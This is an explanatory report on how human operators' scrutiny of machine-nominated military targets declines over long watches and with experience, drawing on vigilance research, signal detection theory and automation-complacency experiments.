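# How operators' scrutiny of machine-nominated targets changes over long shifts and with experience

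## What a confirming operator does and how scrutiny is measured

Several militaries now use software that searches drone video, satellite images and other intelligence and proposes objects or people to attack. Each proposal is called a target nomination. In many of these systems, the software cannot act on its own nominations, and a person called the confirming operator approves or rejects each one. Some are false nominations, meaning that the proposed object or person is not a valid target. For example, the software may mistake a civilian truck for a missile launcher or mark a building that the enemy left months ago. The operator is there largely to stop false nominations.

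Officials put great weight on the confirming operator. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Others are more doubtful. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a US congressional commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

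Part of this dispute can be tested by measuring how many false nominations an operator rejects, and whether that number falls by the tenth hour of a shift or the third month with the system. Psychologists have studied closely related questions since the Second World War, when British radar observers searching for submarines from the air missed more signals as their flights went on. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews this history.

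### The task, step by step

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it is used. Computer-vision models scan live satellite or drone feeds, and a yellow box appears on the user's screen around anything they label as a potential target. Analysts review the label and validate it if they agree. The same map shows radar, signals intelligence and documents, so analysts can check the imagery against them. A user then selects the detection, compares the available aircraft or guns by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike. Sensor feeds afterwards show the result.

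More than one person usually handles a nomination. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army corps that developed the platform in exercises, traces the chain from intelligence analysts to decision-makers who choose targets, then to firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. In principle, each of them can stop a false nomination. But a chain of four people is a stronger check than one person only if the later ones examine the evidence themselves and do not treat earlier approval as evidence.

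Confirming a target takes little physical effort. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer showing an audience how to move a detection into the targeting workflow: "left click, right click, left click". Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that in trials, soldiers on the ground approved targets on a phone or tablet. It also relays a Palantir representative's example, in which the platform sent a target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot had only to release the missile to confirm.

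Detection software searches the whole image, which trained analysts would otherwise do themselves. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* presents this as a way to save analysts time, not to replace them. The operator then judges the boxes the software has marked. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Approving a false nomination is an error of commission. An operator who judges every box correctly can still make an error of omission by missing a target the software did not mark.

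The pace of decisions limits how long anyone can examine each target. Probasco reports that army leaders hope for firing units that make 1,000 decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". If the roughly 20 people in the targeting cell she studied split those decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. One person handling all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each.

The people who do such work now sit mostly in headquarters and intelligence cells, and their number is growing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that every US combatant command (the regional and functional headquarters that run operations) held Maven licences by early 2026, and that US forces used the system to strike Iran that year. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In October the Marine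 Corps opened the system to all its commands, after some 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO has had its own version since 2025, according to heise online's *Palantir*. Kahn and colleagues list Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which produce targeting recommendations, and Ukraine's Delta, which combines sensor data and offers recommendations. Only some Maven users confirm targets, since the system is also used for logistics and routine paperwork, such as the Marines' situation reports.

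### Approval and veto

Some weapon systems need an operator's approval to strike, while others can strike unless the operator intervenes. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 makes this distinction, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives its definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but the operator can override it. People often call these arrangements "in the loop" and "on the loop", respectively. Maven sends fire orders to artillery units only after a human approves them. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems can engage incoming missiles and aircraft on their own once their operators activate the automatic setting.

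Policy partly determines the boundary between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. Some weapons could work fully autonomously, but militaries field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The definitions may also change, because a presidential memorandum orders an update of the directive. The US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in June with concerns about the memorandum.

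The difference between veto and approval rules matters most for the study of scrutiny when the operator's attention lapses, meaning that they do not take in the case at all. Under a veto rule, the engagement then goes ahead. Under an approval rule, an operator who lapses and does nothing delays the engagement or loses the target, which is the safer failure for anyone the machine has wrongly marked. That protection disappears if the operator approves by habit, because they can approve a target during a lapse.

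An operator asleep at an approval console lets no false nominations through. A test that counts silence as rejection would therefore wrongly credit this operator with catching every error.

### Catch rate and false rejection rate

The catch rate is the share of false nominations that the operator rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct nominations that they reject. A study needs both because an operator can have a perfect catch rate without examining anything. Under that scoring rule, the sleeping operator has a catch rate of 100%, but also a false rejection rate of 100%. An operator who approves everything isn't examining anything either, and scores zero on both.

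Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is not enough to measure scrutiny, because it can rise while an operator catches fewer false nominations. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 nominations are false. An operator who rejects 80% of the false nominations and 10% of the correct ones makes 105 mistakes, approving 10 false nominations and rejecting 95 correct ones. Later in the shift, the same operator rejects only 60% of the false nominations and 4% of the correct ones. That makes 58 mistakes, with 20 false nominations approved and 38 correct ones rejected. Accuracy has risen from 89.5% to 94.2%, although the number of wrongly approved targets has doubled.

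Measuring either rate requires knowing which nominations were false. In an experiment, the tester plants the false ones. In combat, the truth may emerge late or never, and the institutions that might establish it have limited capacity. Military Times cites a May 2026 inspector general's review that found the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and that funding for a civilian-harm data platform had ended. Even in the laboratory, the catch rate is hard to estimate because false nominations are rare. If an operator rejects 8 of 10 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. A precise estimate needs many errors or many operators, but adding errors makes the machine less like the reliable one the study is supposed to represent.

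### Sensitivity and response criterion

When a catch rate falls, the operator may have become worse at telling correct nominations from false ones, or just less willing to reject. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates these two explanations. It assumes that each nomination looks suspicious to the operator to some degree. For correct nominations, the degree of suspicion follows a bell curve centered on a low value. For false nominations, it follows a bell curve of the same width centered on a higher value. The curves overlap, so no rule sorts every nomination correctly. The operator sets a threshold and rejects any nomination that looks more suspicious than that.

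H is the catch rate and F is the false rejection rate. The z of a percentage is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that percentage of the curve's area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28.

Now place the curve for correct nominations at 0, the curve for false nominations at a distance d′ to its right, and the threshold at k. The share of correct nominations beyond the threshold gives z(F) = −k. The share of false nominations beyond it gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

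d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is sensitivity, the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. At 0 the operator is guessing. The response criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, k − d′/2, which comes to:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher c means that the operator wants more evidence before rejecting a nomination, and therefore rejects fewer of them.

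The early operator above, with H at 80% and F at 10%, has d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = 0.22. The later one, with H at 60% and F at 4%, has d′ = 0.25 + 1.75 = 2.00 and c = 0.75. The catch rate has dropped 20 points, while the ability to tell good nominations from bad has hardly changed. If d′ had fallen to 2.00 and c had stayed at 0.22, the catch rate would still be about 78%, so nearly all of the loss comes from a greater reluctance to reject.

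Lapses in attention produce a different pattern. If the early operator approves a quarter of all cases without taking anything in, both rates fall by a quarter, to 60% and 7.5%.

| Operator | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c | False nominations approved, of 50 | Correct nominations rejected, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 10 | 95 |
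| Later, more reluctant to reject | 60% | 4% | 2.00 | 0.75 | 20 | 38 |
| Early operator with lapses in a quarter of cases | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 | 20 | 71 |

The last two operators let through the same number of false nominations, so the catch rate alone cannot distinguish them. They need different remedies, though, because instructions about the harm done by a wrongful strike might move an operator's threshold but do little for someone who is not looking. Lapses appear in the table as a mixture of lower sensitivity and a higher criterion, so recognising them takes further evidence, such as response times or eye movements.

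A high criterion is not always a fault. The National Academies chapter links the criterion to a person's goals, expectations and view of the consequences, and suggests that observers may become more cautious about reporting a signal because they learn how rare signals are. With 50 false nominations in 1,000 and a d′ of 2.12, an operator whose sole aim was to make as few mistakes as possible would set c near 1.39 and catch only about 37% of the false nominations. The early operator in the example behaves as if approving a false target were about 12 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, and the later operator as if it were about 4 times as bad. A commander who praises low error counts or fast throughput can therefore lower the catch rate even when operators are not tired.

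### Minutes, hours and weeks

"Over time" can mean three things in this field, and the evidence for each comes from different research.

Time on task is how long an operator has worked at the station without a break. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as time on task grows. According to the National Academies chapter, it is complete within 20 to 35 minutes in many laboratory tasks. To measure it, a researcher keeps one person at one station, spreads planted false nominations evenly over the session and compares how many the person catches early and late. Participants should not know when the session ends, because people often recover when they know they are about to finish (the end spurt). Breaks and rotation between posts are the natural remedies.

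Hours awake and hours on shift are separate from time spent at the screen. Two operators may each have spent 20 minutes at the screen, one four hours after waking and the other after twenty. Studies of hours awake or on shift give the same short test at different points in a shift, or after different amounts of sleep. A ten-minute break cannot make up for a lost night of sleep, but changes to rosters and larger crews might.

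The remaining clock counts weeks of experience with the aid. Trust is the operator's expectation that the aid is right, and dependence is the share of cases in which the operator goes along with it. Both may rise or fall with experience, and this change is called trust drift. GZERO Media (2026) relays the journalist Katrina Manson's account of an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is one anecdote, and high dependence proves little without the two rates, since accepting everything is correct when every nomination is correct. Experience can also sharpen scrutiny. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed the algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and had worked with the developers to improve it. To study the effect of experience, researchers must follow the same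 people for weeks, or compare newcomers with equally rested veterans. Sleep does not correct misplaced trust, but feedback on errors that the operator let through might.

On a real watch, all three clocks run at once. An operator may be 90 minutes into a session, eleven hours into a day and four months into using the system, so it is hard to tell from a field study which of these caused a low catch rate. In a short test, all three are near zero. The 236 West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues surveyed on a target-identification task took a median of 12 minutes. The losses that separate studies find for each clock can't simply be added together, because a tired person's scrutiny may decline faster within a session, and a person who has already stopped checking has less scrutiny left to lose.

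## Laboratory experiments on long watches

Psychologists have studied time on task in the laboratory since the 1940s, mostly with one kind of experiment. A person watches a long stream of nearly identical events and reports the rare one that differs, called the signal. The signal stands in for a false nomination, so the share of signals reported corresponds to the catch rate, and reports made when there was no signal (false alarms) correspond to false rejections.

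### Mackworth's clock

After the wartime failures on submarine patrols, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He built a simplified radar display called the clock test, which Judi See describes in *Vigilance* (2014), a review for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories. A black pointer moved around a blank dial in steps of 0.3 inches, one per second, and the watcher pressed a key on noticing a double step. Anyone expecting a double step could see it, but they were rare. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, counts 12 in 20 minutes, or one movement in 100.

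The longest sessions ran for two hours. Detection fell sharply between the first and second half-hours and then slowly until the end. The early fall was about 10%, according to the National Academies chapter. The size of the fall varied a good deal across other early experiments. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, reproduces three curves from different laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. At least half of the loss usually happens within the first 15 minutes, according to See's review.

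Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Watchers who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered fully, and feedback on performance reduced or removed the loss. Another group did worse overall because they were waiting for a telephone message while watching the clock, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. A further group had a second display that showed an aircraft approaching a "danger zone". Telling them to be on high alert and expect more signals once it arrived made no difference to their performance.

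The danger-zone briefing had no effect, but the telephone message, which also urged people to be attentive, did help. The Dalhousie review's summary, that urging people to be attentive had no effect, is therefore true only of the briefing. The telephone call was also an interruption, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the words or the ringing helped. A later study by Jenkins, in 1958, suggests that interruptions help by themselves. Stopping the watchers for 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced both the missed signals and the slowing of their responses.

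### Criterion or sensitivity

In the early 1960s Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory used signal detection theory to test whether watchers lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion. They asked people how confident they were in each judgement and concluded that the criterion became stricter during a watch while sensitivity held steady. This evidence was limited because the detection rate in their 1963 study did not fall. In their more demanding 1965 experiments, a light flashed every 3.5 seconds, with some flashes slightly brighter than the rest, and participants had to answer "yes" or "no", and "sure" or "not sure", to every flash. Again they found no drop in sensitivity (d′).

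Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported in 1963 that sensitivity did fall over the watch. Their watchers looked for brief pauses in a smoothly moving clock hand. Sensitivity fell even on a forced-choice version of the task, in which the watcher has to pick one of the alternatives offered, so reluctance to report a signal cannot explain the worse scores.

Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity falls only when a task demands difficult sensory adjustments. The Dalhousie reviewers find this unlikely, since Mackworth and Taylor saw the same loss in easy and hard versions of their task, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were between those two in difficulty. A better explanation was the event rate, which is the number of events per minute the watcher has to judge, whether or not they are signals. Jane Mackworth tested this in 1965 with flashing lights and found that sensitivity fell when the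 flashes came quickly but held steady when they came slowly.

In a 1979 experiment by Parasuraman, participants heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some did a simultaneous task, listening for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, where the sound itself contained all the information they needed. Others did a successive task, listening for a tone slightly louder than usual, which required them to remember the usual loudness. Detections and false alarms both declined in all four combinations of task and rate, a sign that participants had adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Sensitivity (d′) declined only in the group that had to compare sounds at the faster rate with a remembered standard. Swets, reviewing the literature in the same period, described a fast rate as one event every 2.5 seconds or less. Where studies found a significant loss of d′, it was around 20%, and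 a stricter criterion accompanied almost every decline in performance.

In 1995, See and three colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity had fallen in the vast majority of the conditions. The average drop was 0.73, measured in units of the leftover variation within each experiment. The effect of event rate was less regular than Parasuraman's rule implied. Faster events greatly increased the loss when people compared sights or sounds with a remembered standard, and when they compared symbols that were all in front of them. Faster events went with slightly smaller losses when people compared symbols with a remembered standard, or sights or sounds that were all present.

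Confirming a target is often a successive task, since the operator compares a blurred vehicle with a memory of what a launcher looks like. But even the fastest pace discussed earlier, one decision every 3.6 seconds, is slower than the 2.5-second boundary in Parasuraman's rule. Under that rule, the operator's criterion should rise during a watch and sensitivity should stay mostly the same. The boundary comes from experiments with tones and flashes, though, and a drone image takes much longer to judge. A pace that leaves a listener idle could easily overload someone checking a picture against radar and intelligence reports.

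### Lapses that pass for something else

Jerison and Pickett pointed out in 1963 that a watcher may not be looking. Looking away, daydreaming and falling asleep all produce lapses, which look like a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

Studies with few false alarms also have trouble distinguishing a loss of sensitivity from a change of criterion. Suppose that a watcher detects 90% of signals early in a session and 80% late, and raises no false alarms in either period, with 100 non-signals in each. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a false alarm rate of zero, researchers commonly substitute a small figure, here about 0.5%. Sensitivity then appears to fall from 3.86 to 3.42. But a pure change of criterion would produce the same detections if it also cut the true false alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.13%, or from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 800, and a sample of 100 non-signals is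 too small to show that change. The same problem arises with a confirming operator who almost never rejects a correct nomination.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many reported losses of sensitivity arose this way. In their experiment, people watched for words naming four-legged creatures. One group saw only everyday objects among the non-signals, while the other also saw some creatures without four legs, which drew false alarms. When the researchers pooled all non-signals, both groups appeared to lose sensitivity. When they compared signals only with the words that drew false alarms, the loss disappeared but the shift in criterion remained. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, objected to the theory and method behind this argument and defended the older findings on event rate and memory. The Dalhousie reviewers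 agree that Thomson's team passed over large parts of the literature. The team's statistical point still stands, and it also applies to A′, a popular alternative measure of sensitivity that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. Simulations by McCarley and colleagues show that A′ drops when the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity stays the same.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found a way to separate the possibilities. They used signals and non-signals of many strengths and plotted how often people reported a signal at each strength. The result is an S-shaped curve, and each explanation changes it differently:

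- A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, so that people need a stronger signal before they report it.
- Lower sensitivity makes it less steep.
- Lapses lower its ceiling, because an inattentive person misses even the most obvious signals.

Researchers compared the first and last blocks of a visual watch in 99 young adults. By the last block, the participants' criterion had become stricter, their sensitivity had fallen, and their lapses had become more frequent.

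Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez tested how general this was in a 2023 commentary, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*. They applied the same method to existing data from 553 people, who had judged the direction of arrows and reported when the central arrow sat slightly out of line. An earlier analysis of a large set of such data, using A′, had found a clear loss of sensitivity, but the curves showed robust changes in criterion and lapses and none in sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to hold a standard in memory, and that their memory of it faded while their eyesight did not. This fits Parasuraman's result with the loud tones. If they are right, a reference picture beside each nomination might prevent much of any sensitivity loss in operators, though none of these studies tested that.

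Replications have found similar results. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the study online and found decisive evidence for lapses, strong evidence for a stricter criterion and only anecdotal evidence for lower sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, ran a preregistered replication in which the stricter criterion and lapses together accounted for the largest part of the decrement.

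The tasks above all involve seeing small physical differences. A confirming operator also has to weigh evidence, and it is less clear how that changes over a watch. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley showed participants four three-digit readings every 1.5 seconds and asked them to judge whether the numbers came from a normal source or from one with a different average. Between the first and last four minutes, lapses increased and people became less inclined to guess "signal" during them. Their estimates of the average became more precise, however, which partly offset this, and the detection rate barely changed.

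### Why watchers decline

When See surveyed the field, the theory with the most support among vigilance researchers was that watching uses up a limited supply of mental capacity faster than the brain can restore it. According to an older rival theory, the cause is underload, meaning the task is so dull that the mind wanders. According to a third, resource control theory, capacity stays constant but people stop directing it at the task, either because their self-control slips or because they choose to think about something else.

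The strongest evidence for depletion comes from studies of what people do during an interruption. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, had 266 students watch small ovals, shown one every 1.2 seconds, for any that appeared slightly further from the centre of the screen than usual. After two blocks, some rested for under two minutes with a countdown, some watched for a particular letter instead, and the others carried on. All then returned to the ovals. Sensitivity, measured by A′, rose from 0.915 to 0.931 after the rest, but fell from 0.910 to 0.886 after the letter task and from 0.908 to 0.883 among those who had carried on. Responses slowed by 18 milliseconds after the rest, 33 after the letter task and 70 among those who had carried on. A second experiment with 521 students added two memory tasks as interruptions, and performance was again best after rest and worst among those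 who had carried on.

Helton and Russell argue that underload theory gives no reason to expect this order, because a countdown is no more exciting than a different task. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, since a person resting can think about anything, which is what a bored watcher wants to do. The whole watch also lasted less than five minutes in the first experiment and about seven in the second, and a shift in response criterion alone can lower the A′ score.

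Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they detected certain signals almost automatically. These people then kept up their performance throughout a watch, while performance declined among people whose task still needed deliberate effort. If boredom caused the decline, the easier, more familiar task should have suffered most.

Other findings fit the depletion account less well. Mackworth's watchers recovered quickly after a telephone message, which would be odd if they had run out of capacity. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a short review for the US research organisation MITRE, adds that people perform better on a watch under threat of electric shock. Both results suggest that tired watchers have spare capacity that they do not always use. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) found support for models in which mind wandering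 contributes to the decline, though an association does not show whether the wandering causes the errors.

Harder tasks do not reliably produce larger declines in performance. Jerison had people watch three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources of information in watches lasting several hours and found little or no decline, although participants missed many signals throughout. Steady performance over a long session can therefore mean that people performed poorly from the start.

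Expectation explains why the criterion rises, which none of these theories does directly. Watchers often start by reporting more signals than there are, and as they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer. Craig found strong support for this in the results of 30 published studies. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of events that were signals from 2% to 36%. When signals were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them, and the criterion rose more during the session. Sensitivity did not change with time.

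Training can contribute to the decline in operators' performance during a watch. According to Gawron, trainees usually see many signals in a short time, come to expect that rate on the job, and show a larger decline than experienced watchers. Training with fewer signals reduces the decline. The National Academies chapter also reports that people trained with frequent signals detect more of them later, whatever the later rate. Both findings could hold if frequent signals in training raise initial detection but also make it decline more. Military instructors who fill a course with planted false nominations may see both effects.

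Without feedback, a watcher who reports fewer signals may conclude that there are fewer to report, and so require even stronger evidence before reporting one. Gawron calls this the vicious circle hypothesis. Operators who confirm machine-nominated targets are exposed to this effect because they seldom learn which of their approvals were wrong.

### Does the laboratory create the decrement?

In 2013 the psychologist Peter Hancock raised the more basic objection that laboratory tasks create the decrement that researchers then try to explain. Volunteers sit alone in front of a dull display that someone else designed, with nothing at stake and no permission to stop. People at work can stretch, talk, look out of the window or rearrange the job, so we may learn little about them from a decline in the laboratory.

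Studies of people who monitor screens for a living give this some support. See's review describes a 2011 experiment by Donald and Donald in which 42 working CCTV operators watched 90 minutes of footage from diamond-processing plants, looking for four suspicious behaviours. They alternated between concentrating and taking what the researchers called "time-outs". About 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. The operators were managing their own attention, as Hancock's argument would suggest, but they missed anything that happened during a time-out.

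Laboratory volunteers also rest between events when the events arrive at regular intervals. Scerbo and his colleagues made the intervals irregular, so that watchers could never safely look away, and performance got worse. Machine nominations also reach the confirming operator at irregular intervals.

The main reply to Hancock is that the problem did not begin in a laboratory. Trained and motivated aircrews missed real submarines before Mackworth built his clock. See goes further and concludes that studies with more realistic displays have found no significant departure from the traditional results. Her examples support a weaker claim than that:

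- Pigeau and colleagues inserted simulated aircraft into the live air picture at NORAD, the command that watches for aircraft entering North American airspace. The operators could not tell them from real ones. Overall, time on task had no effect on detection. A decrement appeared only on the midnight shift.
- Head and Helton replaced simple shapes with photographs of forests and cities, and detection still declined. This answers the complaint about artificial images but keeps the rest of the laboratory setting.
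- Van Leeuwen and colleagues had 30 ship's officers stand four-hour watches in a realistic bridge simulator for eight days. At the end of each watch they responded more slowly and lapsed more often than at the start. The researchers measured this with a separate vigilance test, so the result shows that the officers were less alert without showing that they overlooked ships.

The NORAD study is the closest of these to target confirmation. See treats it as confirming the laboratory findings, but it supports Hancock's view at least as well, since professionals at their own consoles maintained their performance except at night. It suggests that the laboratory decrement is a real weakness that good working conditions can mask and lost sleep can reveal. The size of the loss in a classic experiment should therefore not be used without adjustment to estimate the loss for a trained crew on a day shift.

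### From a missed signal to a wrong approval

In a classic watch experiment, a watcher whose attention lapses doesn't respond and so misses the signal. At a targeting console, the effect of a lapse depends on how the designers set up the decision.

| Design | What the operator does during a lapse | What happens to a false nomination | Effect on the measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic watch, with a signal in place of a false nomination | Reports nothing | The watcher misses it | Falls |
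| Approval required, case expires | Does nothing | No strike follows | Rises if the tester counts expiry as rejection |
| Approval required, operator clicks by habit | Approves | It passes | Falls |
| Veto | Does nothing | The engagement goes ahead | Falls |

The veto arrangement is nearly the same as the laboratory watch, because in both a person must speak up about a rare event or it goes through. Findings on lapses and rising response criteria should therefore apply most directly to this arrangement.

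Expired cases reverse the usual pattern if testers score them as rejections. Suppose the operator from the earlier example, who rejects 80% of false nominations and 10% of correct ones, now lets a quarter of all cases run out of time because they aren't looking. The measured catch rate rises to 85% and the false rejection rate to 32.5%, so the operator appears more suspicious when they are paying less attention. Testers need to count expired cases separately to detect the inattention.

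Habitual approval more closely resembles the errors people make in another laboratory task, the Sustained Attention to Response Task. Digits appear one after another, and the participant presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3. The typical error is to press for the 3 as well. A 2024 analysis by Bedi and colleagues attributed these errors to a bias towards responding, and noted that the digits are too easy to tell apart for the task to be a good measure of vigilance. The task is therefore a poor substitute for Mackworth's clock but a useful warning about approval consoles, because people who have pressed the same key many times in a row will press it again for something they could easily have recognised.

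The cause of a lapse also matters. Buckley (2016) describes microsleeps, periods of half a second to 15 seconds in which a drowsy person's eyes partly or fully close and they stop responding. Under an approval rule, an operator in a microsleep cannot click "approve", so a false nomination waits or expires, but a daydreaming operator can still approve it. Under a veto rule, both operators let it through.

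A test based on McCarley and Yamani's method could tell these failures apart in real operators. It would include some subtle false nominations and some blatant ones, such as a box around an empty field. An operator whose criterion has risen will approve more of the subtle ones but still reject the empty field, while one who approves the empty field was probably not looking.

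## Experiments on how people check an aid that is usually right

Mackworth's watchers had to find every signal themselves. An operator confirming machine-nominated targets works with software that has already searched the image and is usually right, which gives the operator another reason to stop looking. Psychologists call it automation complacency when a person checks an aid less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Most experiments measure how many of the aid's errors people miss, but few work out how much checking would have been worthwhile. Critics argue that without this, a missed error doesn't prove complacency.

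### Two hours with a conflict detector

In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration planned software that would warn air traffic controllers of aircraft at risk of colliding. The software would not detect every conflict, so Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested whether people who relied on such warnings would overlook the conflicts the software missed. Forty students with no air traffic control training watched 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. They had to report any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path, and any aircraft whose altitude reading had changed to three Xs, the sign of a faulty transponder. Half of the students had an aid that announced matching altitudes. It missed two of the 24 matches, one about 15 minutes into the session and one in the last 10 to 15 minutes.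 The researchers had warned these students that it would miss a few.

The aided students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed (two for each of 20 people), and the unaided students caught 36 of the same 40. The researchers had expected the aided group to do worse, and increasingly so towards the end. The aided students were slower to notice the aid's first miss, taking 28 seconds on average against 14, but the groups hardly differed on the second. Every undetected conflict came in the last half-hour, so the catch rate fell from 100% in both groups to 75% with the aid and 80% without it. Two hours at the screen reduced detection more than the aid did, although an experiment with 20 people in each group could easily have missed a moderate effect of the aid.

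The design of the task probably kept the aided students looking. They had to keep reading the altitude figures to find the Xs, which the aid did not announce, and those figures also showed the conflicts. The students also had no other work to do.

### Monitoring alongside other work

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions, each made up of three 10-minute blocks. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or a little over half. For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

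People detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people detected nearly every failure, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

This kind of complacency therefore seems to require competing work, which would also explain why Thackray and Touchstone did not find it. An operator who only judges nominations in a test may catch almost every error, then miss most of them in a headquarters, where the same person also answers messages, matches weapons to targets and writes reports.

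Some of the constant group worked with a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so frequent failures alone did not keep people alert. The swings from good to bad and back may have stopped the other group from settling into a habit. The figures also suggest that a person with a more reliable aid can let more malfunctions through than a person with a less reliable one. If an aid misses 12% of malfunctions and the person catches 33% of those, about 8% escape both. An aid that alternates between the two levels misses nearly 30% on average, but if the person catches 82% of those, about 5% escape both. This calculation assumes that the 33% figure, an average over the whole constant group, holds for the people who had the more reliable aid.

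Real automation often fails much less than once in eight cases. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail just once, either early or late in a session, and found that fewer people noticed the late failure. Some of what looks like complacency may be the ordinary vigilance decrement. In Bailey and Scerbo's *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007), people also flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching displays for failures. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. They did worse with displays that took more mental effort to check, and their monitoring got worse as they gained experience with the system.

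### Accepting a wrong diagnosis

All of these experiments tested errors of omission, since the aid gave no alert and the person had to notice the problem unprompted. Approving a false nomination is instead an error of commission.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied errors of commission. They trained engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, a warning light came on and an aid gave a diagnosis, which the student could check against gauges and graphs before ordering a repair. Students had to click to see each reading, which stayed visible for ten seconds, so the computer recorded exactly which ones they opened. They also had two other tasks, one of which was to record the carbon dioxide level every minute. The researchers told the students that the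 aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 42 students worked with the aid for three 40-minute blocks. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students, 24 (57%) caught the wrong diagnosis and 18 accepted it. Of 14 students who diagnosed the same fault without an aid, 13 got it right.

The click records show that 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than usual, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit. Students who accepted the error spent no longer than they had on correct diagnoses.

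Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in, and tested this in a second experiment with 88 students. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and a questionnaire then asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but could not report them correctly, and three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but accepted it anyway.

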